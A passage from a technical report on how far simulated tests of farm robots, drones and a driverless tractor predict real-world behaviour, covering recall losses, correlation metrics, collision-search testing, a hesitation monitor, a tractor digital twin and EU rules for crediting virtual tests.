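| 3 | Real | From the orthomosaic | Simulated | Simulated | 0.83 | – | – |
| 4 | Real | From the orthomosaic | Real software on the orthomosaic | Simulated | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Real | From a real high-altitude flight | Real software on the orthomosaic | Simulated | – | 0.75 | 0.35 |
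| 6 | Real | From a real high-altitude flight | Real software on live video | Real drone | – | 0.73 | 0.23 |

The mean values for the real fields come from seven sets of aerial images, each in four orientations. Real weed positions lowered recall by four points. The simulator had scattered weed clusters over the whole field, whereas real clusters were concentrated in certain parts, so the researchers suggest randomising the clusters more widely. The map from the orthomosaic did not lower recall, but the real detection software lowered it by six points.

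Recall fell by only eight percentage points between levels 1 and 4. The planner's advantage in flight length shrank more, from a path 57% shorter than a full survey in simulation to one 38% shorter on the real images. An engineer who stopped testing at level 4 would still have expected the drone to find about three quarters of the weeds outdoors.

### Two real flights

In the two real flights, the drone found 73% and 23% of the weeds. Both times it got stuck alternating between opposite moves, such as north and south, and the researchers had to end the flight by hand. In simulation, the planner had learned to land when more searching was no longer worthwhile, which had largely stopped this looping. The researchers suggest a separate check that forces a landing when the drone keeps repeating the same moves, which would be a sensible protection for any drone that flies without a supervisor.

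The level 4 average predicted the result of the first flight well and that of the second very poorly. The planner found 83% of the second field's weeds at level 4, so that field was not unusually hard. At the intermediate level, which used the map from the real high-altitude flight, recall in trial 2 dropped from 0.83 to 0.35. It dropped to 0.23 when the researchers also switched to the real drone. The map therefore accounts for 48 of the 60 percentage points lost in trial 2, or 80%, and for 25 of the 27 lost in trial 1.

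The high-altitude flight took 16 photographs from 35 metres up, too high for the camera to show the plants reliably. The resulting map contained 5% of the weeds in trial 1 and none in trial 2. The maps from the orthomosaic contained only 23% and 30% of the weeds, but the planner still found all the weeds in one case and 83% in the other. The planner could work with a very incomplete map, but not with one that had no correct information.

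The simulator in the 2025 study could not have produced a map with no weeds. It removed a fixed share of them, 20% at the standard setting, so most always remained. This treats map errors as noise that affects only some weeds, but a photograph taken from too high up can miss every weed for the same reason. Test engineers should therefore include runs in which an input is blank, out of date or from the wrong field, as well as runs in which it is slightly inaccurate. For example, if the carrot robot uses a map of public footpaths, they should test what it does when the map shows none.

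A simple check before take-off might have saved the second flight. If the high-altitude photographs show almost no weeds, the drone could fly row by row, which van Essen and colleagues had already found more efficient without a map. They propose taking the photographs from a lower altitude, which would make the flight longer, or using detections from previous flights.

The last step, from level 5 to level 6, is harder to interpret because the real drone replaced the simulated one at the same time as live video replaced the stitched orthomosaic. The detection software had found practically every weed in view on the orthomosaic, but it found only about 55% on the video. Overall recall fell much less because the drone needs to detect each weed only once. If the misses were independent, the software would find a weed 91% of the time in three looks, but a robot driving towards a person may not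 have time for that many.

The share of the loss assigned to each part also depends on the order in which the parts were replaced. Poor video probably does more damage when the map is useless, because the drone then has only the video to rely on. An earlier version of the experiment, with four sets of images, gave a different breakdown for the first four levels. The real map lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.69, and the real detection software made almost no difference. That version used different detection software, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a difference of a few points between levels should not be given much weight. The 48-point drop in trial 2 is much harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single trial.

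The real-world evidence comes from only two flights, both over one field, with plastic plants as the "weeds". Their true positions were easy to record, but they vary less than real weeds in shape, colour and growth stage. Recall also measures only how well the drone finds weeds. Missing one harms nobody, and a drone that finds them all could still hit a power line, so collision avoidance needs separate tests.

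### Correlation and error

Researchers who compare many controllers or tasks usually summarise the agreement between simulation and reality in one or two numbers. A common choice is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where xᵢ is the score of controller i in simulation, yᵢ is its score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line. A value near 0 means that the simulated score says little about the real one. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between xᵢ and yᵢ. The root-mean-square error is similar but gives more weight to large differences.

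A simulator's scores can correlate strongly with real results and still have a large error. If a simulator scores every controller 20 percentage points too high, the correlation is 1 and the mean absolute error is 0.20. *DREAM* (2026) reports that robots succeeded 7 to 14 points less often in simulation than in reality, with one exception, but that the comparison between controllers remained valid. Such a simulator can help an engineer choose between two controllers, but its score for the better one does not reliably estimate how often that controller will fail.

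The drone flights are an extreme example of high correlation despite large errors. Level 4 gave recalls of 1.00 and 0.83, compared with 0.73 and 0.23 in the real flights. The mean absolute error is 0.435, but the correlation is exactly 1, as it is for any two points that rise together.

A simulated test that is too easy cannot separate good controllers from bad ones. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that nearly all the controllers it tested scored between 90% and 95% in Libero, a popular simulator, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. Naïo's quick check in a flat three-row field had the same weakness.

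The correlation between simulated and real results also depends on what changes between tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 runs on real robot arms. It tested five controllers, all vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction or the objects themselves. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.99, depending on the simulator and the change. In VLA-Arena, one of the simulators, it was 0.99 for changes to the wording but only 0.24 for changes to the lighting and image quality. Each correlation is based on only five controllers, so one unusual result can shift it considerably.

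Pearson correlation also does not directly test whether the controllers are ranked correctly. With unfamiliar objects, VLA-Arena had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 but a rank correlation of only 0.50, which is calculated from the order alone.

In the same study, unfamiliar objects lowered performance most on the real robots, whereas a changed layout lowered it most in VLA-Arena. A team that relied on this simulator would probably have worked on the wrong weakness. For safety tests, comparing which changes do the most damage is arguably more useful than any correlation of overall scores.

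When engineers check the physics separately by replaying real commands in the simulator, they can express the mismatch as a replay error,

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²,

where s is the state of the robot, such as its position and speed, at each of T moments. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it when a real test would be too expensive or dangerous, because it needs only recorded data. It covers only the kinds of movement in the recording, however. A log from dry soil gives no information about skidding on wet clay.

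### The Genie Sim result

*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports one of the closest matches so far between simulated and real robot arms. It compared them on 22 combinations of robot and task, with tasks such as sorting fruit, stacking blocks and folding towels. The correlation was 0.97 and the mean absolute error was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated results were at most 0.11 too low and 0.08 too high.

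To achieve this, the team matched every simulated layout to a real one and, for the newer tasks, trained the controllers on real recordings of the same task. For 14 of the combinations, it also adjusted the simulator to match the equipment's measured behaviour, which reduced the mean error from 0.055 to 0.044. Such adjustments do not always transfer, even to another simulator. When the team moved its fitted model of a sponge to a different physics program, the error in the sponge's position rose from about 2.5 centimetres to 52, and the simulated robot failed to lift it.

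The Genie Sim result shows that a simulator can reproduce tasks that engineers have measured closely, but nobody can copy a field's layout that exactly, and a farm robot has to work in places nobody has measured. The drone's second flight failed because of a map made that day, which no earlier calibration could have covered.

The correlation of 0.97 is also partly due to the choice of tasks. The real scores ranged from 0.24 for stacking blocks to 1.00 for sorting fruit, so much of the correlation comes from the simulator reproducing large differences in difficulty between tasks. Among the nine combinations with real scores above 0.8, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.70. A robot nearly ready for release should score in this upper range, where the simulator is less informative.

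Each score is an average over the stages of a task, so a robot that picks up an object and then drops it gets half the points in a two-stage task. A harmless drop gets the same score as a dangerous one. Yang and colleagues do not give uncertainty intervals.

Averages like these hide rare failures. Suppose one version of the carrot robot fails to stop for 1 person in 1,000 and another for 1 in 50. Their success rates, 99.9% and 98%, differ by 0.019, less than half of Genie Sim's mean error. A simulator with that accuracy could easily rank the more dangerous version first. Genie Sim used 30 to 100 runs for each combination where it gives a number. Even 100 runs without a failure would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. Engineers therefore also search for rare failures, for instance by rebuilding real drone flights in simulation and looking for small changes that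 lead to a collision.

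## Rebuilding real drone flights in simulation to find collisions

Surrealist, a test method from researchers in Switzerland, uses the log of a real drone flight to rebuild that flight in simulation. It then changes the surroundings step by step to find a layout in which the drone crashes or nearly crashes. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) introduces the method with a farming example. The owner of a crop-monitoring drone has seen it fly safely past one small building and wants to know whether it would also fly safely past a larger building or on a different route, but it isn't practical for him to fly every variation.

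### From a flight log to a simulated copy

The drone ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with the PX4-Avoidance add-on, which uses a camera to steer around obstacles. The same software can fly a virtual drone in Gazebo, the simulator that Naïo first used for Oz. Replaying the recorded commands there would not reproduce the flight, because the virtual drone's weight, motors and sensors differ slightly from the real ones and the real flight had wind. The researchers therefore gave the virtual drone the same mission and searched for the obstacle that would make it fly the same path.

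The real flight took place in an empty car park with a cargo container 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and high in the middle. The drone climbed to 3 metres, flew to a point about 20 metres away and landed. The search started with a 3-metre cube near the direct route and used no information about the container's size or position.

The search adjusts one property of the box at a time. For the sideways position, it simulates the flight with the box 4 metres further left and 4 metres further right, keeps the better match and continues from there. After several moves in the same direction, it doubles the step. If neither direction helps, it halves the step, and after repeated failures it turns to the next property, such as length or rotation. The search is greedy, meaning it accepts only improvements. It therefore needs fewer simulations, but it can get stuck at a layout that is better than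 similar layouts but not the best overall.

Each candidate layout gets five simulated flights, because identical runs differ, and the search compares their average path with the real one. The measure of similarity is dynamic time warping,

D(i, j) = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)},

where d is the straight-line distance between point i of the simulated path s and point j of the real path t. The minimum allows the comparison to move along one path while waiting on the other, so two flights along the same route match even if one was slower. The search therefore has little reason to get the speed right, although speed determines how much room a drone needs to stop.

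Khatiri and colleagues ran ten searches from each of two starting positions of the cube:

| Starting position | Warping distance, before and after | Largest gap between the paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 383.5 → 63.2 | 6.87 m → 1.14 m |
| Second | 116.1 → 59.1 | 2.25 m → 1.05 m |

Simulated flights in identical surroundings differed from one another by an average of 58.5, so the search could hardly have matched the real flight more closely. It needed about 65 to 75 layouts, which took up to five hours.

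The remaining gap of about 1.1 metres is large for a safety test, since the researchers treat anything closer than 1.5 metres to an obstacle as unsafe. The searches also ended with different boxes that all produced nearly the same path, and none matched the real container. In one of them, the search moved the cube by 2 metres, turned it by 30 degrees and added 2.8 metres to its height, which left it far from the shape of a container 12 metres long. These results come from a single real flight, and a box that gives the right path on one route may give the wrong one on another.

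### Searching for a crash

The second phase uses the same search with a different goal. It now minimises

F = S + 2M,

where M is the drone's smallest distance to any obstacle during the flight, and S is the smallest sum of its distances to all the obstacles at any one moment. S draws the obstacles together around the path, and M rewards a near miss with one of them.

For this experiment, Khatiri and colleagues set up a separate simulated mission instead of using the car park. The drone flew about 50 metres out and back past a block the size of a small building. They placed a second block 15 metres to the side, where it did not affect the flight, and let the search move it. The drone flew through each layout ten times.

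All ten searches found a layout in which the drone crashed. On average, it hit a block in 25% of the flights through the final layout and came within 1.5 metres of one in 84%, including the crashes. In the starting layout, its smallest clearance had been 3.36 metres. A search needed about 37 layouts, or 370 simulated flights. The layouts were chosen for being dangerous, so these percentages don't show how often the drone would crash in ordinary flying.

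When the two blocks stood slightly closer together than in the dangerous layout, the drone flew safely around the outside every time. The most dangerous gap was one that the drone sometimes entered and sometimes avoided. An engineer who tested only a wide gap and a very narrow one would have missed the problem.

Khatiri and colleagues don't report flying a real drone through any of the dangerous layouts, so the crashes remain predictions. The first author's dissertation, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), summarises the second experiment as starting from a "replicated" scenario, but describes in detail the same purpose-built simulated mission. The experiments therefore test each half of the method separately. None of them starts with a real flight log, generates a dangerous variation and then tests that variation on a real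 drone.

### Plausible layouts, but few of them

A real log lets the search start from a flight that happened, and collecting it takes no extra work because the autopilot records every flight. The random fields in the Oz study covered far more variety, but their ground was rougher than any on which Naïo tested. An engineer with limited time has good reason to look first at small changes to flights that customers really make.

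Relying on flight logs limits testing to places where somebody has flown. Pilots tend to avoid places where they expect trouble, so the logs may include few flights beside power lines. A safe flight also doesn't show that similar flights are safe, since moving a block slightly was enough to turn safe flights into crashes.

Results from an annual competition suggest that Surrealist searches narrowly. Since 2024, researchers have entered programs that look for dangerous obstacle layouts for PX4, with Surrealist as the baseline. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the scores in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*. Under the 2025 rules, Surrealist tied for fifth place overall. Its layouts were the least varied of the seven programs on all three missions, with diversity scores of 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.42 to 0.57 for the next lowest program. A company that relied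 on Surrealist alone would learn a lot about only a few kinds of layout, so it makes more sense to use it alongside randomly generated fields than instead of them.

### Cheaper stand-ins for the simulator

Simulating hundreds of flights per search is slow. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) simplified PX4's simulator so that it ran about ten times faster. They used the simplified version to predict which layouts were dangerous, then checked only those in the full simulator. Their program won overall in 2025.

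Shrinah and colleagues later replaced the simple simulator with a small neural network. It predicts the drone's smallest clearance from ten numbers that describe the size, position and rotation of two boxes. They trained and checked it on 2,716 simulated flights along one straight route. To use it on another mission, the program shifts and rotates a straight stretch of that mission onto the training route. The program can then screen large numbers of random layouts and send only the most promising to the full simulator.

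Of 900 layouts simulated in this way, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of the random layouts used for training. But training and testing together took 3,616 simulations, and 375 is about 10% of that total, no better than random generation. The network saves simulations only if engineers reuse it on many missions, and an autopilot update that changes how the drone avoids obstacles could force them to train it again.

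Its accuracy also depends on the mission. The typical error was 0.50 metres on the training route and 0.71 metres on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once. On missions that crossed it two or three times, the error rose to 1.35 and 1.46 metres, almost as large as the safety distance. This is a problem for farm use, because a spraying drone crosses the same field dozens of times in parallel lines. Readers also can't tell from the published figures how many dangerous layouts the network wrongly dismissed, because those layouts were never run in the full simulator.

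### The same search on a four-legged robot

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapts Surrealist to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that the Zurich company ANYbotics builds to inspect industrial plants. The team transferred only the second phase and left the rebuilding of real runs for later. The search started from five hand-designed layouts, such as a narrow corridor and a pair of boxes.

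| Navigation program | Tests | Reached the goal | Halted by the safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 429, generated against the older program | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| Newer | The same 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| Newer | 422, generated against the newer program | 68.3% | 11.1% |

A halt counts as a failed mission here, but it also means the robot's protective layer intervened before a predicted collision, so the figures are better evidence about navigation than about injuries. Old tests are not enough for a new version, as the last two rows show. With two offset boxes, the newer program never triggered the safety stop in the old tests but triggered it in 8.3% of the tests generated against it.

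ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had worked with it directly. One wrote that Surrealist had already shown every failure they had seen. But in the same six months, field tests of the released software revealed two new kinds of failure, and the company asked for simulated tests to reproduce them. The engineers' main worries about realism were sensor noise, moving objects and obstacles less regular than boxes and cylinders, all of which are at least as serious on a farm.

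A set of 400 tests took more than four hours until the team moved it to a simulator that runs many robots in parallel on a graphics processor. According to MazraehKhatiri, the same set then took less than ten minutes, so engineers could run it after training each new version.

### One requirement, from simulation to the field

In *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024) propose a way to check whether simulated results hold in real flight. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical parts.) Engineers link each test to a written requirement, then check that requirement in component tests, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and finally outdoor flights. In one example, a drone has to complete a flight in gusts of up to 23 miles per hour (37 km/h) while straying less than 5% from its path. The engineers use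 the same mission and, as far as possible, the same monitoring scripts at each stage, so they can compare the recordings to see where simulation and reality differ for that requirement.

Surrealist lacks this last step, but its dangerous layouts would suit it, with foam or netting in place of buildings. However, Agrawal and colleagues give no results from field flights. They also warn that popular simulators offer only steady wind or statistical turbulence and don't model how the surroundings shape gusts, so a drone that passes the wind test in simulation may meet a very different gust at the end of a row of trees.

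### A monitor for hesitation in flight

No set of tests covers everything, so the Swiss group also built Superialist, a monitor designed to run during flight. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) look for inconsistent or contradictory steering commands within a short time, which they call decision uncertainty. The test drone has one forward-facing camera and must turn to look around. When its avoidance software can't settle on a route, it sends rapid heading changes in alternating directions.

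The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to restore it. The researchers trained it on five-second stretches of heading commands from calm flights. It restores similar stretches well but erratic ones badly, so it raises an alarm when the average error over four overlapping stretches passes a threshold.

To test the monitor, three people looked at plots of 731 simulated flights and labelled each as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain. The monitor recognised uncertainty well. It detected 84% of the uncertain flights in one set and 93% in the other, and 90% and 96% of its alarms were correct. Predicting danger was harder:

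| | First set (189 flights) | Second set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights with a false alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Share of alarms in unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |
| Average warning before the drone came within 1 metre | 50 seconds | 42 seconds |

Most of the errors involve drones that hesitated and then found a safe way through, or that flew steadily into danger. There was no sign of uncertainty in 9 of the 25 unsafe flights in the first set and 15 of the 138 in the second.

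The two sets differ mainly in how the researchers generated the flights. The second came from the original Surrealist search, while the first came from a version that also rewarded erratic behaviour and produced more varied cases. The share of unsafe flights detected was 87% in the second set and 52% in the first. The 52% figure is rough because it is based on only 25 unsafe flights, but conditions on a farm are more likely to resemble those in the first set.

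The 50-second warning depends on how this drone flew. At the first alarm in the first set, it was on average 3.45 metres from the nearest obstacle, and it wavered there, taking 50 seconds to get about 2.5 metres closer. A spraying drone travelling at 5 metres per second would cover that distance in half a second. Each alarm is based on four stretches of flight spanning 12.5 seconds, in which the spraying drone would fly more than 60 metres. All the tests took place in simulation with stationary obstacles.

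### Wires, workers and a tank of liquid

The drone in these experiments was a small quadcopter without a spray tank, so accident records are a better guide than the experiments to what a search for farm drone collisions should vary. Wires contributed to both the Japanese and the Australian accidents described earlier. Surrealist's obstacles are solid blocks that stand on the ground, and moving or resizing them cannot produce a thin cable between two poles. A realistic test would also need a simulated camera that misses the cable as often as a real one does. At a distance of 10 metres, a wire 1 centimetre thick covers only about half a pixel in a camera with 640 pixels across a 70-degree view. If the software never detects the wire, the drone will not hesitate, so Superialist would probably give no warning.

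Workers and animals move, so the search would have to vary when they set off and where they go. It would also need the true size of a spraying drone, including its long rotor arms. The original test software, like the Oz oracle, treated the machine as a point, and the team changed this only when it modelled ANYmal as a box.

The liquid changes how the drone brakes. If it has to keep its height while stopping, the shortest possible braking distance is roughly

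d = v² / (2√((T/m)² − g²)),

where v is the speed, T the maximum thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take a drone that weighs 20 kilograms empty and 30 kilograms full, with motors that can lift 40 kilograms. At 7 metres per second, it needs at least 1.4 metres to stop when empty and 2.8 metres when full. The formula leaves out reaction time, the time needed to tilt and the sloshing of the liquid, which can push the drone forwards just as it brakes.

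A changing load also undermines the first phase of Surrealist, which can alter only the obstacles. If a drone with a full tank swings wide around a tree because of its weight, the search may reproduce the path by making the tree bigger. The simulated flight would then match the log with a tree of the wrong size, and every variation built on it would start from that error. Engineers could reduce this risk by recording the tank level and setting the virtual drone's mass to match before the search begins.

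Some accidents involve no obstacle in the flight path. In the Fukushima accident, a small sideways movement of the stick tipped over a drone on the ground, which slid into an assistant. Khatiri and colleagues' general method allows a search to vary the pilot's commands, but their experiments did not do so. Such a search could start from the log of any routine battery change and slightly shift the timing and direction of the stick movements. To recognise the result as dangerous, the test oracle would have to keep monitoring the drone after touchdown and include the people standing nearby.

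## A tractor's digital twin and what would make it evidence for certification

Khatiri and colleagues found layouts in which a simulated drone crashed, but they did not fly a real drone through them. Before accepting such results as safety evidence, an assessor would want to know how closely the simulated machine matches the real one. At the Technical University of Munich, Hallman, Pindl and Oksanen (2026) measured this for the AMX G-trac, a tractor the university uses for research on driverless work. *Digital Twin Modeling of a Highly Automated Agricultural Tractor* describes the digital twin they built to try out ideas indoors, in any weather. They do not present it as safety evidence, but it gives a good idea of how closely a research team can model a tractor with the data that manufacturers publish.

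### How the team built the twin

The G-trac is a modified Lindner Lintrac 130, a 136-horsepower diesel tractor. A computer can steer each axle separately. The tractor turns tightly when the axles point in opposite directions and moves diagonally when they point in the same direction.

The twin runs in Mevea, a simulator for heavy machinery. The team divided the tractor into a front axle, a rear axle and a body that includes everything else. Each part needs a mass, a position and an inertia tensor, which describes how strongly it resists rotation. Manufacturers publish the total weight but not these values, so the team exported the tractor's 3D model from the video game Farming Simulator 25, checked some of its dimensions against the real machine and loaded it into engineering software. They assumed a material and a density for the axles, calculated the axle weights and subtracted them from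 the measured total to get the body's weight.

The team also simplified the mechanics, so each axle in the twin swivels as a whole under the body and there is no suspension. The tyre friction, stiffness and damping are Mevea's default values, and the terrain also came with the software. The steering is a digital twin in the strict sense because the team checked it against this particular tractor, but the tyres and ground are generic.

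The third part of the model is the data bus. A tractor's electronic units exchange short messages over shared wires called a CAN bus, usually in the ISOBUS format, which lets tractors and implements from different makers work together. The team replaced the wires with a virtual bus. A script in the simulator writes each value, such as a steering angle, to a text file, and a second script reads the file and sends the value as a CAN message. Commands travel back in a similar way. The message-handling code is the same as on the real tractor, but the virtual bus has no separate devices, so it skips the step in which each device on a real ISOBUS network claims an address.

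### The same turns on the tractor and the twin

The team set the same target steering angles on both machines, let them drive, and compared the average angles recorded on the bus, in degrees:

| Target, front / rear | Front axle, tractor | Front axle, twin | Rear axle, tractor | Rear axle, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 (crab) | 10.77 | 10.87 | 9.92 | 10.86 |
| 20 / 0 | 19.65 | 20.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
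| 35 / 0 | 32.48 | 35.97 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 20 / −6 | 19.92 | 20.23 | −5.76 | −4.06 |
| 35 / −12 | 32.30 | 35.87 | −11.82 | −8.00 |

Hallman and colleagues summarise the twin's sideways behaviour as often within 5 to 10% of the tractor's. That is fair for the front axle, where the difference was 1 to 3% at target angles of 10 and 20 degrees and about 11% at 35 degrees. But it understates the difference at the rear axle, which turned about 30% less in the twin than on the tractor when the axles steered in opposite directions.

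These errors can cancel out. If the wheels do not slip, the turning radius is

R = L / (tan δ_f − tan δ_r),

where L is the distance between the axles and δ_f and δ_r are the front and rear steering angles. With the recorded angles, the twin would turn about 12% more tightly than the tractor in the 35 / 0 test but only 3% more tightly in the 35 / −12 test, although both of its axles were further off in the second case. An engineer who compared only the turning circles would have concluded that the twin was at its best there.

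The recorded steering angles may exaggerate the twin's errors. Hallman and colleagues attribute most of the steering differences to the text files, which could not always keep up with the simulator and produced spikes in the record. The twin's heading showed no such spikes. Their explanation is plausible, but an assessor would still have to treat the files as part of the test tool, especially because they also carry the commands. If a command arrives a tenth of a second late at 20 km/h, the tractor travels 56 centimetres further before responding.

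The tractor and its digital twin drove at different speeds, and their heading curves had similar shapes only after the team shifted and stretched them in time. Because of this adjustment, the comparison does not show whether the twin turns as quickly as the tractor.

The twin's smallest turning radius was just under 6 metres, about a metre less than on the standard tractor's specification sheet. Hallman and colleagues attribute the difference to slipping front wheels. However, front wheels that slide sideways normally make a turn wider, so the twin's excessive steering angle is a likelier cause. The error is dangerous because someone who used the twin to plan turns beside a ditch would leave too little room. Naïo made the same mistake with Oz.

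In the straight-line test, the team accelerated the real tractor and its twin and compared their engine and wheel speeds. The twin did poorly. The real transmission varies its ratio continuously and keeps the engine near the speed at which it is strongest, while the twin has a simple stepped gearbox because data for the real transmission were not available. The team gives no percentage for the difference and concludes that the twin's powertrain needs more work.

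### What the twin leaves out

The twin reproduces steering most accurately, but to protect a person in its path, a driverless tractor mainly has to stop. Hallman and colleagues did not model or test the brakes. They attribute part of the acceleration error to their rough figures for the tractor's mass and inertia, and those figures would also affect a braking test.

The twin also leaves out soil, using default tyre values on ready-made terrain, so it cannot predict how far the tractor slides on wet clay. It has no implement, although a raised plough or a half-full trailed sprayer changes the load on each axle, which affects grip and the risk of tipping over. The missing suspension also matters on a side slope. The twin has no cameras or laser scanners, and its simulated field contains no people to detect.

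Mevea can simulate hydraulics and some sensors, and the team names both as possible extensions. But each new part needs its own measurements, and the team struggled to get them for the gearbox.

### A stand-in for hardware, and a twin that runs during work

The message-handling part of such a twin can be useful without accurate physics. *Digital twin prototypes for supporting automated integration testing of smart farming applications* (Barbie, Hasselbring and Hansen, 2024) describes a prototype for machinery that makes silage, which is fermented fodder. The prototype runs the machine's software with emulated versions of all its sensor interfaces. Developers can then automatically test whether the parts of the software work together, even when the machine is out harvesting or does not exist yet.

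Such tests can reveal faults such as mishandling a late message or a missing sensor reading. Most of the ArduPilot bugs likewise needed no particular hardware to appear. But an emulator reproduces only the behaviour its programmers know about. If a sensor's manual gives the wrong unit and the programmers rely on it, the software will pass the test and fail on the machine. Barbie and colleagues also published the code for a small model car so that others can repeat the method, which is unusual. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving and found that 80% released no code, data or other test material.

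In the AgroRobottiFleet project in Denmark, the digital twin is meant to run while the robots work. The 23.4 million kroner project develops fleets of Robotti, a field robot made by project partner Agro Intelligence. Aarhus University, which leads the safety work, describes a simulator for trying out situations in advance, such as replanning routes after one robot fails. During field work, the system compares what each robot perceives with what the simulation predicts. If the difference is too large, the robot reduces its autonomy. If the designers have not considered the situation, it switches to manual operation. Aarhus University's *Key Contributions* describes the last step as a complete halt, after which an operator advises the robot.

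Comparing the model with the field during operation avoids one of the main problems with digital twins, which is having to show in May that the model will fit the field in June. But it is hard to choose how large a mismatch should make the robot slow down or stop. A robot that makes one comparison per second makes 36,000 in a ten-hour day. If 1 in 10,000 exceeds this limit for no good reason, the robot will slow down or stop three or four times a day, and its owner will want a looser limit. A looser limit would delay the reaction to a real problem.

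The comparison also fails if the camera misses a worker lying in the crop and the simulation does not include that worker, because the two then agree. The Swiss monitor for hesitating drones has the same weakness. A twin like this can therefore supplement the detection of people but not replace it.

The EU project ROBS4CROPS uses its digital twin mainly to plan and control work. *Implementing a digital twin for flexible operation of agricultural robotics* (Van Evert, Bresilla and colleagues, 2024) describes pilots in four countries. For the vineyard robot made by the French company Agreenculture, a simulator checks each planned route before the robot enters the field. In 2022, the project found that it could not rely on satellite positioning at two sites, because the signal was disturbed by tall apple trees in Spain and by metal frames that hold rain covers over the vines in Greece. A simulator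 that assumes good reception would approve a route there that the robot could not follow safely. The project responded with a system that locates the robot using a map of the tree trunks, which look much the same in every season.

### How a virtual test can earn credit

The most detailed rules on this question are for road vehicles. The UN's New Assessment/Test Method combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the UN's guidance on the method recommends comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. The EU has put similar principles into law in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests for fully automated passenger and goods vehicles. Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer wants credit for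 simulated braking tests of a driverless tractor.

The manufacturer first has to state what the test is meant to show, for example that the tractor, without an implement and at up to 20 km/h on level loam, stops within 4 metres once its brakes engage. For this, the simulation mainly needs to model tyre grip accurately. The manufacturer also has to consider how badly people could be hurt if the simulation were wrong, and a model that matters more for safety gets a stricter assessment.

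Next come the errors in the inputs. On level ground, the braking distance d is proportional to v²/μ, so small independent errors in the speed v and the friction coefficient μ combine as

σ_d / d ≈ √[(2σ_v / v)² + (σ_μ / μ)²],

where each σ is a standard error. Suppose that the manufacturer knows the speed to within 2% and the friction, 0.6, to within 15%. The error in the distance is then 15.5%, almost all of it from the friction. A better speed sensor would hardly help, whereas more measurements of the soil would. If the friction is two standard errors too low, at 0.42, the tractor needs 3.7 metres instead of 2.6. Under the annex, manufacturers have to add safety margins for such uncertainty, so the 4-metre claim would survive, but a 3-metre claim would not.

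Manufacturers also have to distinguish uncertainty they could reduce from variation they can only estimate. The G-trac team could replace the default tyre values with measurements, but it could only estimate how much grip varies from one patch of soil to the next. Running the simulation more times with the wrong tyre values would not correct those values or make the estimate of grip variation more reliable.

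The manufacturer then validates the simulation against physical tests at chosen points. Some of these points should lie close to the limit between pass and fail, where a small error changes the result. The annex allows for checks of single parts, such as the tyre or sensor model, as well as of the whole system. There is good reason to do both, because errors can cancel each other out, as the G-trac's steering errors did. The approval authority may also carry out its own physical tests.

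Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend counting two kinds of disagreement separately. If the tractor stops in time in the simulation but not on the track, the result is false confidence. If it fails only in the simulation, the result is a false alarm, which wastes time but injures nobody. An overall correlation does not distinguish the two. The number of physical tests also matters, because 20 matched tests without a case of false confidence rule out only rates above 14%, at 95% confidence.

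The assessment is also supposed to define the range of conditions in which the virtual tool may support approval. With the G-trac, for example, a team that had compared only the 20-degree turns would have expected front-axle errors of 2 or 3% at 35 degrees, where they were 11%. The annex requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios to show that the tool performs the same way outside them. A few test drives can make this plausible but cannot prove it.

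Finally, the manufacturer has to store every version of the simulation used to produce certification data, trace each result to its version and keep a "simulation handbook" up to date. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a new sensor model, a retrained program or a change to the vehicle can invalidate part of the earlier evidence. This is harder to manage with farm machines, because a farmer can change the vehicle without a software update by fitting different tyres or hitching up another sprayer.

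Under the annex, each manufacturer proposes how closely simulation and reality must agree and justifies that figure for the simulation's purpose. There is no general pass mark. This flexibility is sensible because vehicles and tests differ so much, but it leaves the hardest decision to the manufacturer and the assessor.

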